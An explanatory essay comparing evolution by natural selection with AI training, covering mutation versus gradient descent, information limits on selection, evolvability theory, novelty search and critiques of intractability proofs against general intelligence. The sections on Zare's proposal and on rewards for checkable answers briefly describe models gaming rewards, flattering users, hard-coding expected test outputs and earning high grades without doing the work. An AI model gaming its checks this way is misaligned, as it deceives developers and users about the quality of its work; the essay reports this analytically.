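A simple loss function shows how much mutation size matters. Let U = ½|x|², half the sum of the squares of N parameters, which is a round bowl with its lowest point at zero. Suppose we keep only mutations that lower the loss. By Whitelam and his co-authors' formula, the expected fall per trial is about 0.4σ|x| when mutations are small, so it grows with mutation size σ. But a random mutation changes all N parameters, and nearly all of that movement is at right angles to the downhill direction. Because the bowl curves upwards, this adds ½Nσ² to the loss on average. The expected fall is therefore greatest when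 σ is about 1.2|x|/N. About a quarter of mutations then lower the loss, and the expected fall per trial is about 0.4/N of the current loss, so halving the loss takes about 1.7N trials.

Gradient descent can halve the loss in one step. The gradient here is x, so a step size of 0.3 multiplies every parameter by 0.7 and the loss by 0.49, regardless of the number of parameters, N. Calculating the full gradient usually takes only a few times as much computation as calculating the loss once.

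| Parameters | Trials to halve the loss by mutation | Time at 1,000 trials a second | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 17 | under a second | 1 |
| 1 million | about 1.7 million | 28 minutes | 1 |
| 100 billion | about 170 billion | more than five years | 1 |

These figures assume someone keeps shrinking the mutations as x approaches zero. If their size were fixed, progress would eventually stall. A population can test many mutants at once, which saves time but not computation.

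The round bowl is close to a worst case for mutation, because every parameter matters equally. If only a few directions affect the loss, mutation's efficiency depends more on the number of those directions than on N. This may be why researchers have been able to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters using evolution strategies, which perturb the parameters at random and move towards the versions that score better. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, but selection only compares outcomes, so it can work on choices that have no slope, such as whether a body has four legs or six. Selection's inefficiency in the example is therefore a reason for engineers to prefer gradient descent only where they have a gradient to use.

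### How much information selection can add

Another way to compare the processes is by how much information selection can add to a genome in one generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has kept one child in eight, which corresponds to 3 bits of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, used this example in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and called that figure the speed limit on evolution.

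The physicist David MacKay found that the limit depends on whether organisms reproduce sexually. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), he considered a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good sites. In each generation the fitter half of the offspring survive.

Without sex, offspring differ from their parent only by new mutations, most of which are harmful in a genome that is already better than random. A higher mutation rate gives selection more variation to choose from, but the average harm grows in proportion to the number of mutations, while the spread in fitness grows only with the square root of that number. The population therefore gains at most about one bit per generation.

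With sex, offspring combine the sites of two parents. The variation comes from reshuffling genes that have already survived selection, and on average it does no harm. The number of good sites varies among offspring with a standard deviation proportional to √G, where G is the number of sites in the genome, so keeping the better half gains on the order of √G bits. For a genome of 100 million sites, that is on the order of 10,000 bits.

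The √G result relies on each good site adding the same amount to fitness, whatever the other sites are. In real genomes, the effect of one gene often depends on others, and sexual reproduction may break up combinations that work well. Critics of MacKay's model have argued that this makes his large figure irrelevant to actual organisms.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that doesn't need this assumption. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely state of a population from what mutation and chance alone would produce. The gain per generation is at most kNC bits, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. Older limits were tighter by a factor of N because they came from models that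 left out chance. A population can approach the new bound only when selection on each site is weak.

With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could in theory specify a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, since some selection was probably strong and environmental changes may have reversed earlier gains. Still, the "handful of bits" per generation in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is at best an estimate of the typical rate, not a proven limit.

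About 300,000 generations separate us from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 300,000 bits since then, or less than 40 kilobytes. At 600 bits per generation, the total would be about 22 megabytes. Even that is only about 3% of what the genome can hold, which suggests that the step from an ape's brain to ours didn't need a long list of new instructions. Those instructions could still have been hard to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess.

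Biologists also haven't agreed on which kind of information to measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes "reproductive information", which uses the fitness landscape to shorten an organism's description. The justification is that only selection could plausibly explain the large amounts of it found in even the simplest living things.

### What can evolve and what can be learned

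In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant addressed which abilities selection can produce, which can't be determined from bits per generation. In his model, every situation x has an ideal response f(x), either +1 or −1, which could stand for fleeing or staying. An organism's genome encodes some rule r for responding. Its performance is the average of r(x)f(x) over the situations it meets, so a rule that is always right scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores 0. In each generation, selection tests a limited number of mutants and keeps one that performs noticeably better. If none does, it keeps one that performs about as well.

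A class of ideal responses is evolvable if this process can get as close as we like to any member of the class, and the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a problem with 100 inputs, a polynomial requirement such as 100³ is a million, which is feasible, while an exponential requirement such as 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, far too many to be feasible.

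*Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) describes Valiant's model as a constrained form of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In PAC learning, a learner sees random situations labelled with the right responses and must efficiently find a rule that is very likely to be nearly right. Valiant's model adds the constraint that an evolving organism never sees the labels, and its survival depends only on its overall score. Learning theorists call the equivalent operation a correlational statistical query, in which the learner proposes a rule and finds out approximately how well it correlates with the ideal one.

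Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it efficiently from such queries alone. One direction is easy, because a learner can imitate evolution by querying each mutant's performance. To prove the other direction, Feldman turned a learning algorithm into an evolutionary one. He first showed that the learner needs only yes-or-no answers about whether a correlation exceeds some threshold, a step that *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) recounts. Whether a suitably designed mutant survives can supply such an answer.

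A learner with labelled examples can estimate these correlations itself, as *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains for statistical queries in general. Therefore, whatever can evolve in Valiant's model can also be learned from examples.

Some rules that can be learned from examples can't evolve by natural selection. Suppose a panel has 100 switches in random positions, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of switches in some secret subset are on. A learner with slightly more than 100 labelled examples can almost always identify the subset by solving linear equations. Selection can't, because every rule based on a wrong subset is right exactly half the time, even if the subset is wrong by only one switch. No mutant does better than its parent until one happens to have the right subset, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets.

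In this model, evolution can't find anything that learning can't, which contradicts the sceptic's third premise. Whether the result carries over to general intelligence depends on the model's assumptions, and a sceptic has good reason to dispute some of them.

Valiant's model assumes a target, an ideal response to every situation, and defines fitness as agreement with it. The sceptic thinks evolution succeeded partly because it had no such target. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* relaxes Valiant's assumption somewhat by proving that the same classes remain evolvable when the ideal shifts slowly over time. The result still doesn't cover organisms that change what counts as a good response, as predators and prey do for each other.

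The learner also gets labelled examples, but nobody has a list of the right responses for a general-purpose mind. The learner could instead try out rules in the same environment and observe how they perform. But then it would have the same information as evolution and might need as many trials.

Feldman's theorem is also about whole classes of responses, and the classes that researchers have shown to be evolvable are simple. For a fixed distribution of situations, the known classes listed in Yu and Zhou's *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) include conjunctions ("flee if it is large and close and moving"), disjunctions, and rules that add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. Nobody has shown that what a human brain does belongs to an evolvable class. It didn't have to belong to one for the brain to evolve, because evolution had to produce a brain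 only once, from one starting point.

Gradient descent is also closer to evolution than to the best possible learner. With a squared error, the gradient for one example is 2 × (output − target) × (slope of the output). The target appears only in a product with the slope, and averaging that product over many examples amounts to a correlational query. The rest of the expression doesn't involve the target. Feldman's *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) uses the fact that any statistical query splits this way. Gradient descent on large, noisy batches therefore has trouble with the secret switches much as selection does, though training on single examples with very precise arithmetic can in principle get around the restriction. The theorem proves that learning is more powerful than evolution, but this doesn't automatically apply to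 the learning that AI companies do. It also gives no reason to think that selection outperforms gradient descent.

### Peaks that evolution cannot reach in time

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) showed that on some fitness landscapes a population may never reach any peak, even a low one. The usual worry is that it will get stuck on a low peak. The paper used the NK model, in which a genome has N genes and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K others. When K is 0, every gene can improve separately and the climb is short. For K = 2, Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes where, from some starting points, every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. If the length doubled with each added gene, 100 genes would mean about 10³⁰ steps.

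Populations don't always move uphill, so he also considered other ways they can move. Finding a local peak in the NK model with K = 2 is among the hardest problems in PLS, a class of problems in which any point with no better neighbour is a solution. Most complexity theorists believe some PLS problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. If so, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in feasible time on every such landscape.

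Two other results support this conclusion. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof that a search using only fitness values needs, in the worst case, on the order of 2^(n/2)√n evaluations to find a local optimum among strings of n bits. For 100 bits, that is roughly 10¹⁶ evaluations. The proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, found that evolving a new biological function takes exponential time on many landscapes, even where selection favours progress over a broad region around the target.

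Like the intractability arguments that van Rooij and others make about AI, Kaznatcheev's theorem concerns the worst case, and real landscapes may be easier. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019), which builds on his work, makes this point about its own bounds and adds that a single number is an idealisation of biological fitness. It also describes an advantage of hard landscapes, which is that a population that never reaches a peak can always improve, so evolution can remain open-ended even in an unchanging environment.

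The theorem doesn't favour evolution over training, because a landscape too hard for every efficient procedure is also too hard for gradient descent. It also doesn't show that general intelligence is out of reach for either, because neither has to find an optimum. Our ancestors' brains only had to be better than their rivals', and engineers stop training a network when it is good enough to use, usually well before the loss reaches a minimum.

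## What evolution selects for and what AI training optimises

The theorems about hills and peaks assume that fitness is a fixed height that depends only on an organism's design. The loss works this way in most training runs, because programmers specify the function and a network with given parameters has the same loss on the same data whatever other networks exist. Biological fitness rarely depends on an organism's design alone.

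### How fitness differs from a loss

Fitness is relative, as in the Price equation, so if every variant left twice as many offspring, their shares of the population would stay the same. A mediocre variant can spread if its rivals are worse. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (2026) that models built on relative fitness can't show a population dying out, however low its fitness falls.

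They also argue that no single number captures evolutionary success, even in very simple models. One of their examples is an annual plant whose seeds either germinate at once or wait in the soil. Suppose half of all years are droughts. A seed that germinates leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while 80% of waiting seeds survive any year. If all of a variant's seeds germinate, it multiplies by an average of 5 a year, but the first drought wipes it out. If only half germinate, the variant multiplies by 5.4 in good years and 0.4 in droughts. Its yearly average is only 2.9, but it more than doubles over one good year and one drought. An engineer would have to decide in advance whether to score the plants on their average year or their worst, whereas in nature droughts remove the first variant without anyone choosing a score.

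An organism's environment includes its rivals. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* describes an experiment in which Turner and Chao grew a bacteria-infecting virus for 250 generations. In three lineages, there were about five viruses for every bacterium, so the viruses usually had to share a cell. In three others, viruses were so scarce that they almost never did. The crowded lineages became better at competing in shared cells but did poorly elsewhere. One virus from these lineages beat its ancestor whenever the two shared a cell, although it produced fewer offspring when each had a cell to itself. Biologists call such a virus a cheater, and when cheaters take over, the population becomes less productive.

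*The purpose of adaptation* explains how selection can favour the fittest while average fitness falls. If selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours, selection makes selfishness more common, which by itself raises average fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, which lowers average fitness, possibly by more than selection raised it.

*The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* (Huang, Werner and Traulsen, 2012) calculates how often a new mutation would lower a population's average fitness if a mutant's success against each type of opponent were random. If each of these random values has a 10% chance of exceeding the population's present fitness, a new mutation has an 8.1% chance of lowering the average and a 1.9% chance of raising it, and otherwise it dies out. If fitness didn't depend on rivals, no successful mutant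 could lower the average. The result assumes that a mutant's success against one type of opponent is unrelated to its success against another, and the effect would be weaker if they were related.

Sometimes competing types can't be ranked at all. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores for the types can predict every winner. Metz and Geritz (2016) show in *Frequency dependence 3.0* that types can be ranked by competitive strength only under strict conditions, which they call "exceedingly rare" in realistic models. A fixed fitness landscape is therefore usually an approximation, though it can be a good one when the competing variants are very similar.

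Engineers can copy this feature of evolution. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, trained partly against other versions of itself, so its score depended on how good its opponents were.

Natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence either, and sometimes works against it. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quick ones. It also reviews laboratory work in which fruit flies bred to learn better had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae.

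### The argument that engineers can't supply an equivalent

Deery treats the link between survival and intelligence as essential. The argument has these steps:

1. A species' survival needs are the proper measure of its intelligence, and also what most fundamentally shapes it.
2. Evolution doesn't shape artificial systems, so their designers must provide a substitute.
3. Designers could represent the substitute explicitly or replicate it.
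4. It is unclear how to do either with classical AI, deep learning or a combination of the two.
5. Therefore we can't currently build machines whose intelligence resembles that of an evolved species.

This conclusion leaves open the possibility that a machine could perform nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can, and so have general intelligence, without its intelligence resembling an animal's. It would rule that out only if survival needs were the right measure of intelligence for machines as well as animals. That measure is questionable even for animals, since by it the slow pheasants might count as more intelligent than the quick ones.

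Zare (2026) begins *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* with the faults of present systems. Engineers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train on proxies. They use next-word prediction as a proxy for knowledge, and a score learned from people's ratings as a proxy for their satisfaction. A powerful optimiser will exploit any gap between the proxy and the real aim. Zare blames this gap for confident falsehoods, flattery of users and the gaming of rewards, and thinks engineers can reduce these faults but can't guarantee their absence as long as training has a designed objective. Evolution produced general intelligence without an objective that could be exploited.

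Zare therefore proposes a computational ecology called RECLAIM, which is so far theoretical. It would start with many tiny networks of 5 to 50 nodes each. The networks would use energy to process streams of data and gain energy by compressing the data efficiently. Networks that ran out of energy would dissolve, and the survivors would mutate at random. Nobody would compute gradients or specify what the networks should learn.

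Zare concedes that the energy rule is "a designed selection criterion", but argues that it measures whether a network can sustain itself rather than whether it meets a human goal. In practice the difference may be small. Good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent, so a world in which accurate prediction earns energy creates much the same pressure as a loss function for prediction, but without the efficiency of gradients. The researcher would also still face a gap between what earns energy and the general intelligence they hope for. The cheating viruses show that exploitation doesn't require an objective, since they did well at the expense of the others without having been given a score to game.

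### What an engineer could leave out

Shulman and Bostrom draw the opposite lesson from the fact that evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. They expect that an engineer could skip much of the process. The list below gives the inefficiencies they identify in evolution. They state some of the remedies, and the others follow from the problems.

| In nature | For an engineer |
|---|---|
| Selection had to produce the molecules that supply cells with energy | Computers run on electricity |
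| Parasites and immune systems keep evolving against each other | Leave out the parasites |
| Mutations that are reliably lethal keep occurring | Stop producing them |
| Selection makes no use of the fact that different mutations often have similar effects | Use earlier results to predict which changes will help |
| Intelligence uses energy and delays maturity, which can outweigh its benefits | Don't penalise candidates for these costs |
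| In deadly environments, animals die before learning pays off | Let candidates live long enough to use what they learn |
| Populations get stuck on low peaks | Explore more widely, or set tests that gradually get harder |

Animal breeding provides some evidence that selecting directly for a trait helps produce it. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* describes guppies that researchers bred for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the groups differed by 9% in relative brain size and also differed in some cognitive abilities. But the researchers were selecting from genetic variation that the fish already had, which is much easier than producing a new kind of brain. The larger brains also had disadvantages that breeders can accept but that may matter more in the wild. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity,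 digestive efficiency*, large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks.

Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how much computation an engineer would save, but wrote that it might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", a range from a hundred thousand times to ten trillion trillion times. Copying evolution by brute force might require savings of thirty orders of magnitude, so the list alone doesn't show that an engineer could save enough.

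A sceptic can also question whether every item on the list was waste, since parasites may have contributed indirectly to intelligence. One leading explanation of why sex evolved is that it helps hosts keep ahead of their parasites, and in MacKay's model, sex greatly increases the rate at which selection adds information to a genome. That would be a reason to include recombination in a genetic algorithm, but programmers can do this without simulating parasites. To support the objection, the sceptic would have to identify an ingredient whose benefits can't be had without the waste.

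The ancestral environment might be necessary for evolving general intelligence. Some sceptics would insist that an artificial world has to resemble it closely, which would make the search require far more computation. Shulman and Bostrom think an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. They give no experimental evidence for this.

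### Searching without an objective

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) provided the best-known experimental support for distrusting fixed targets. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with small networks and gradually added nodes and connections.

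In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. This score was deceptive because the mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot stuck in one scored well. In the harder maze, a robot on the right route also had to pass through places where it would score much worse.

The other version, novelty search, rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. If x is the place where a robot stopped, its novelty is

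ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots had stopped. The comparison included the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual in their time. A robot that hit the same wall as many others scored low, and one that found a new corridor scored high. The distance to the goal played no part in selection, although the program checked whether any robot had arrived. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores.

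| Test | Runs solved with novelty | Runs solved with distance to goal | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze (40 runs each) | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard maze (40 runs each) | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed (100 runs each) | 5 | 2 | not tested |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as objective-based search, taking 18,274 trials on average against 56,334. It also did better at making a two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was the objective.

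A plausible objective can be no more useful than random scores, as happened in the hard maze. But the fault was in that particular objective, since measuring the distance to the goal along the corridors would have given the dead ends a low score. Other researchers have solved deceptive problems without rewarding novelty, by splitting one objective into several and selecting on each separately.

Novelty search also depended on how its designers defined novelty. Lehman and Stanley defined it by where a robot stopped, which is closely related to the task. When they used the distance-to-goal score instead, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. Without the outer walls, robots could find endless new places to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. Zare accepts that novelty search replaces one objective with another.

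Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that searching for novelty is simply better than pursuing an objective. They doubt that novelty search would work directly for classifying patterns, because a network can keep finding new ways to misclassify them. They also know of no evidence that natural evolution explicitly searches for novelty, but they suggest that it resembles such a search in one respect, since organisms that find a new way of living can escape competition, provided they still reproduce.

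Eric Holloway makes a much stronger claim in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020). He says that optimising an objective function can never lead to fundamental insights, even when the objective is novelty. The maze results don't support this. They show that what a search finds depends on its objective, so the objectives that AI companies use need examining one by one.

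### Predicting text

Pretraining optimises next-word prediction, which looks too simple a target to produce general intelligence. At each word in a text (strictly, each piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If it gives the actual next word a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is a half and about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand.

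The training data might include a receipt that reads "3 tickets at 14.50 each, total 43.50". A model that can predict only that a price follows "total" might give 43.50 a probability of one in a thousand, a loss of about 10 bits. A model that can multiply might give it 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits. Elsewhere in the data, a model that tracks the positions of chess pieces can better predict the next move in the record of a game, and one that can translate can better predict a line of French that follows its English original. These abilities all lower the same loss because people's writing draws on them, so nobody has to list them or design a test for each.

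The target also rewards partial progress. A model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, then a little grammar, then which topics go together. *AI-GAs* objects that a score for general intelligence would give most candidates no signal. Prediction partly answers this objection because it gives a signal even to a network with random parameters. Predicting human writing also partly answers Deery, who considers only representing or replicating what evolution provides. Evolution shaped the minds that produced the writing, so a model trained on it may acquire some of what evolution produced without going through evolution itself.

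Training may not produce every ability its target calls for, because the pressure to learn an ability depends on how often it helps. If one word in 100,000 depends on multiplying prices, learning to multiply them lowers the average loss by only about a ten-thousandth of a bit per word. A model may gain more from memorising common phrases, and it can handle familiar sums by memorising the answers.

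Prediction also rewards matching what people wrote, which isn't always what is true or best. If most writers repeat a mistake, repeating it gives the lowest loss, and a model that perfectly predicts a weak chess player will play weak moves. When the model doesn't know a fact, it still has to assign probabilities to possible continuations, and Zare argues that this is why it produces plausible falsehoods. Text also leaves out much of human thinking. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, and writing about bicycles doesn't include the sense of balance needed to ride one.

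### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Developers can train for some of what text leaves out by giving a model problems and rewarding correct answers. In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If four are right, those four each get a reward of 1, the other 12 get 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the others less likely, in proportion to 0.25. For programming, the reward can depend on whether the code passes a set of tests.

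Here too, one target can require many abilities. Because the reward depends only on the result, any behaviour that leads to more right answers can become more common, including splitting a problem into parts, noticing an error or starting again with another method. In this respect the reward resembles fitness more closely than prediction does, since selection also acts on how an organism fares, whatever means it uses.

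But a model that never succeeds learns nothing from this kind of reward. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 81% of the time. If its chance is one in 10,000, only about one in 600 batches of 16 attempts will include a success. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some problems, which pretraining can provide, and a supply of problems that get harder as the model improves. Shulman and Bostrom suggested much the same with their graded tests.

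Judging only the result also makes gaming possible. A program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs instead of computing them, and a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When such a shortcut is easier to find than the real solution, training can reinforce it, and the ability the test was meant to measure may never develop. Targets based on human judgement have a similar weakness. Zare cites work by Gao and colleagues in which training a language model harder against a learned reward kept raising its score, while its performance on what the score was meant to measure began to fall.

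Some checks are much harder to fool than others. A proof checker accepts only steps that follow from the rules, so a model can't pass with a persuasive but invalid argument. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For ordinary programs, engineers can add hidden tests or change the tests when they discover a trick for passing them. The target then changes over a series of training runs in response to what models do, a little as an environment changes in response to its inhabitants.

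That correction works only if someone notices the trick. Tricks are easiest to notice in mathematics and programming, and much harder to notice in tasks such as choosing a research question that will still look worthwhile in ten years. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but the model being trained can then learn to get high grades without doing the work well.

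## Theoretical arguments that machine learning cannot reach general intelligence

Engineers can replace a training target that misses what they want. Some authors argue that no choice of target, data or method would be enough, because mathematics or the nature of living things rules out machine learning ever reaching general intelligence. Anyone who argues this has to explain how evolution produced general intelligence.

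One way to check such an argument is to replace "machine learning" with "natural selection" throughout. If the premises remain just as plausible, the argument also implies that humans never evolved, so something in it must be wrong. For example, someone might argue that random changes to a complicated system rarely improve it, so no series of random changes could produce a mind. The premise is true of mutations, yet brains evolved. The conclusion doesn't follow, because selection keeps the rare improvements.

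The test doesn't work on every argument. Evolution may have had far more trials than engineers can ever run, so a lack of trials could stop engineers even though it didn't stop evolution. Brains are also made of living cells, and if cells do something that computers can't imitate, evolution's success is weak evidence about software. Even a proof that such searches nearly always fail could be right, because evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. The test also won't persuade anyone who denies that natural selection produced intelligence unaided. An argument that fails the test has a wrong step, but that doesn't show that machine learning will succeed.

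### A proof about learning human behaviour

The most precise argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human must exist. They ask whether the engineer could find such a program in a reasonable time.

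They call this problem AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of all possible behaviours B, a smaller set Bₛ is human-like in that situation. The engineer can draw examples of situations and human behaviours from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(n). The engineer only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and two possible behaviours, one of them right, ε and δ could each be 1/100², or one in 10,000. The engineer would then succeed if one attempt in 10,000 produced a program that was right 50.01% of the time.

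Van Rooij and her co-authors claim that even this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any polynomial in n. Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, on the widely held assumption that the problems known as NP-hard have no efficient algorithm. The proof about AI then runs as follows:

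1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists, since the promise rules out anything in between. Otherwise, answer that none exists.
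5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gets exponentially many situations wrong, however impressive it looks. They apply this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece won't work, because if engineers could efficiently build the pieces and put them together, they could efficiently build the whole, which they argue is impossible.

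### Where the proof goes wrong

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to step 2. The method is supposed to learn human behaviour, but step 2 requires it to learn whatever labels Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on strings labelled with a cipher. It would then fail step 2, and no contradiction would follow.

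The proof works only if the method has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from, which its appendix does require. With that requirement, the theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn every rule that an efficient program can follow, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't establish whether human behaviour is among the rules that are hard to learn.

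Because the proof uses no facts about people, we can replace human behaviour with anything else. Guerzhoy replaces it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although a neural network did so successfully in 2012. A defender could reply that the theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas ImageNet has a fixed size. This objection doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's simpler example, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. That is easy for images of any size, but the proof would also show it to be intractable.

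D isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate the samples, and Van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it excludes far too little. Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly write grammatical sentences, and their chess moves follow the rules, but the restriction also allows distributions without any such structure. A problem can be hard in general but easy in special cases. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard, but easy if each condition involves only two variables.

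One possible repair to the proof relies on the fact that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages with a secret key. Without the key, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the output, so failing to predict it wouldn't show that a machine lacked general intelligence. Learning might become much easier if the data included the person's working or a program for the same algorithm.

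Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, someone would have to describe its distribution mathematically and show that even a learner with a suitable inductive bias would fail. Inductive bias is what a learner favours before it sees any data. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same local patterns all over an image, which makes them good at learning from photographs.

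### How the same limits apply to evolution

Van Rooij and two of her co-authors had already considered evolution in Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They asked whether evolution could efficiently find a way of making decisions that is good enough on average in a given environment. They proved that finding one is NP-hard under three popular theories of the mind, which describe it as a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, a large set of specialised modules, or a system that trades the quality of its decisions against the effort they take. Random mutation doesn't avoid the problem, because complexity limits also apply to random searches.

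Evolution could easily find a mind that considers every option and picks the best, since a short program can describe it. But such a mind would take impossibly long to decide anything. The difficult computation has to happen while the mind is evolving, while it is thinking, or both. Rich and colleagues guess that it was split between the two, and that the world is somehow "friendly", in that it tends to present problems that minds can solve. They describe this as only a direction in which to look for an explanation.

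This guess supports Guerzhoy's side. In a friendly world, the worst cases rarely come up, and engineers work in the same world that evolution did. Van Rooij and her co-authors would therefore need to explain why the world would be friendly to evolution and human thinking but not to machine learning, and a theorem about arbitrary distributions can't provide that explanation.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, a related work on the toolbox theory, rejects the explanation that humans got lucky, because if a coin landed tails 100 times in a row, we would look for something odd about the coin. That reasoning is usually good, but the observation selection effect weakens it here. If people existed only where the coin had landed tails every time, they would all see 100 tails, even if the coin was fair.

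The same work also contains a reply to the objection that intractability results concern only the worst case. The reply is that the results may indeed depend on unusual combinations of conditions, but the purpose of such proofs is to find out which restrictions make a problem tractable. By that standard, the AI-by-Learning theorem is a reason to look for the structure that makes human behaviour learnable rather than to expect engineers to fail.

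Van Rooij and her co-authors could also reply that evolution never solved AI-by-Learning. It didn't have to match behaviour specified in advance, because whatever our ancestors turned into counted as human. This is a fair reply to the test, but engineers who want general intelligence don't have to copy human behaviour either. They only need a machine that can do the tasks.

Children come much closer to solving the stated problem. They see how people behave in a small sample of situations, then behave in human-like ways in new ones far more often than chance would predict. Their genes give them a head start, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any method, including one with the same head start. So either the actual distribution of human behaviour is one of the learnable ones, or children's brains do something that no efficient computation can do.

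### New uses for old things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue for a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm could have general intelligence. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities that things offer an agent with goals. In one of their examples, a robot has to open a coconut, and its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. The argument goes roughly like this:

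1. General intelligence includes the ability to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block can hold down paper doesn't tell you that it can crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm can only work with possibilities that its programmer has already defined.
4. Therefore no algorithm can have general intelligence.

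The third premise is the weak one, because a programmer can define what a machine is able to do without listing what those actions are good for. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, each of which can take one of ten settings every tenth of a second. In one minute, the arm has 10⁴²⁰⁰ possible sequences of movements. These include everything it could do to the coconut with those settings, even methods nobody has thought of.

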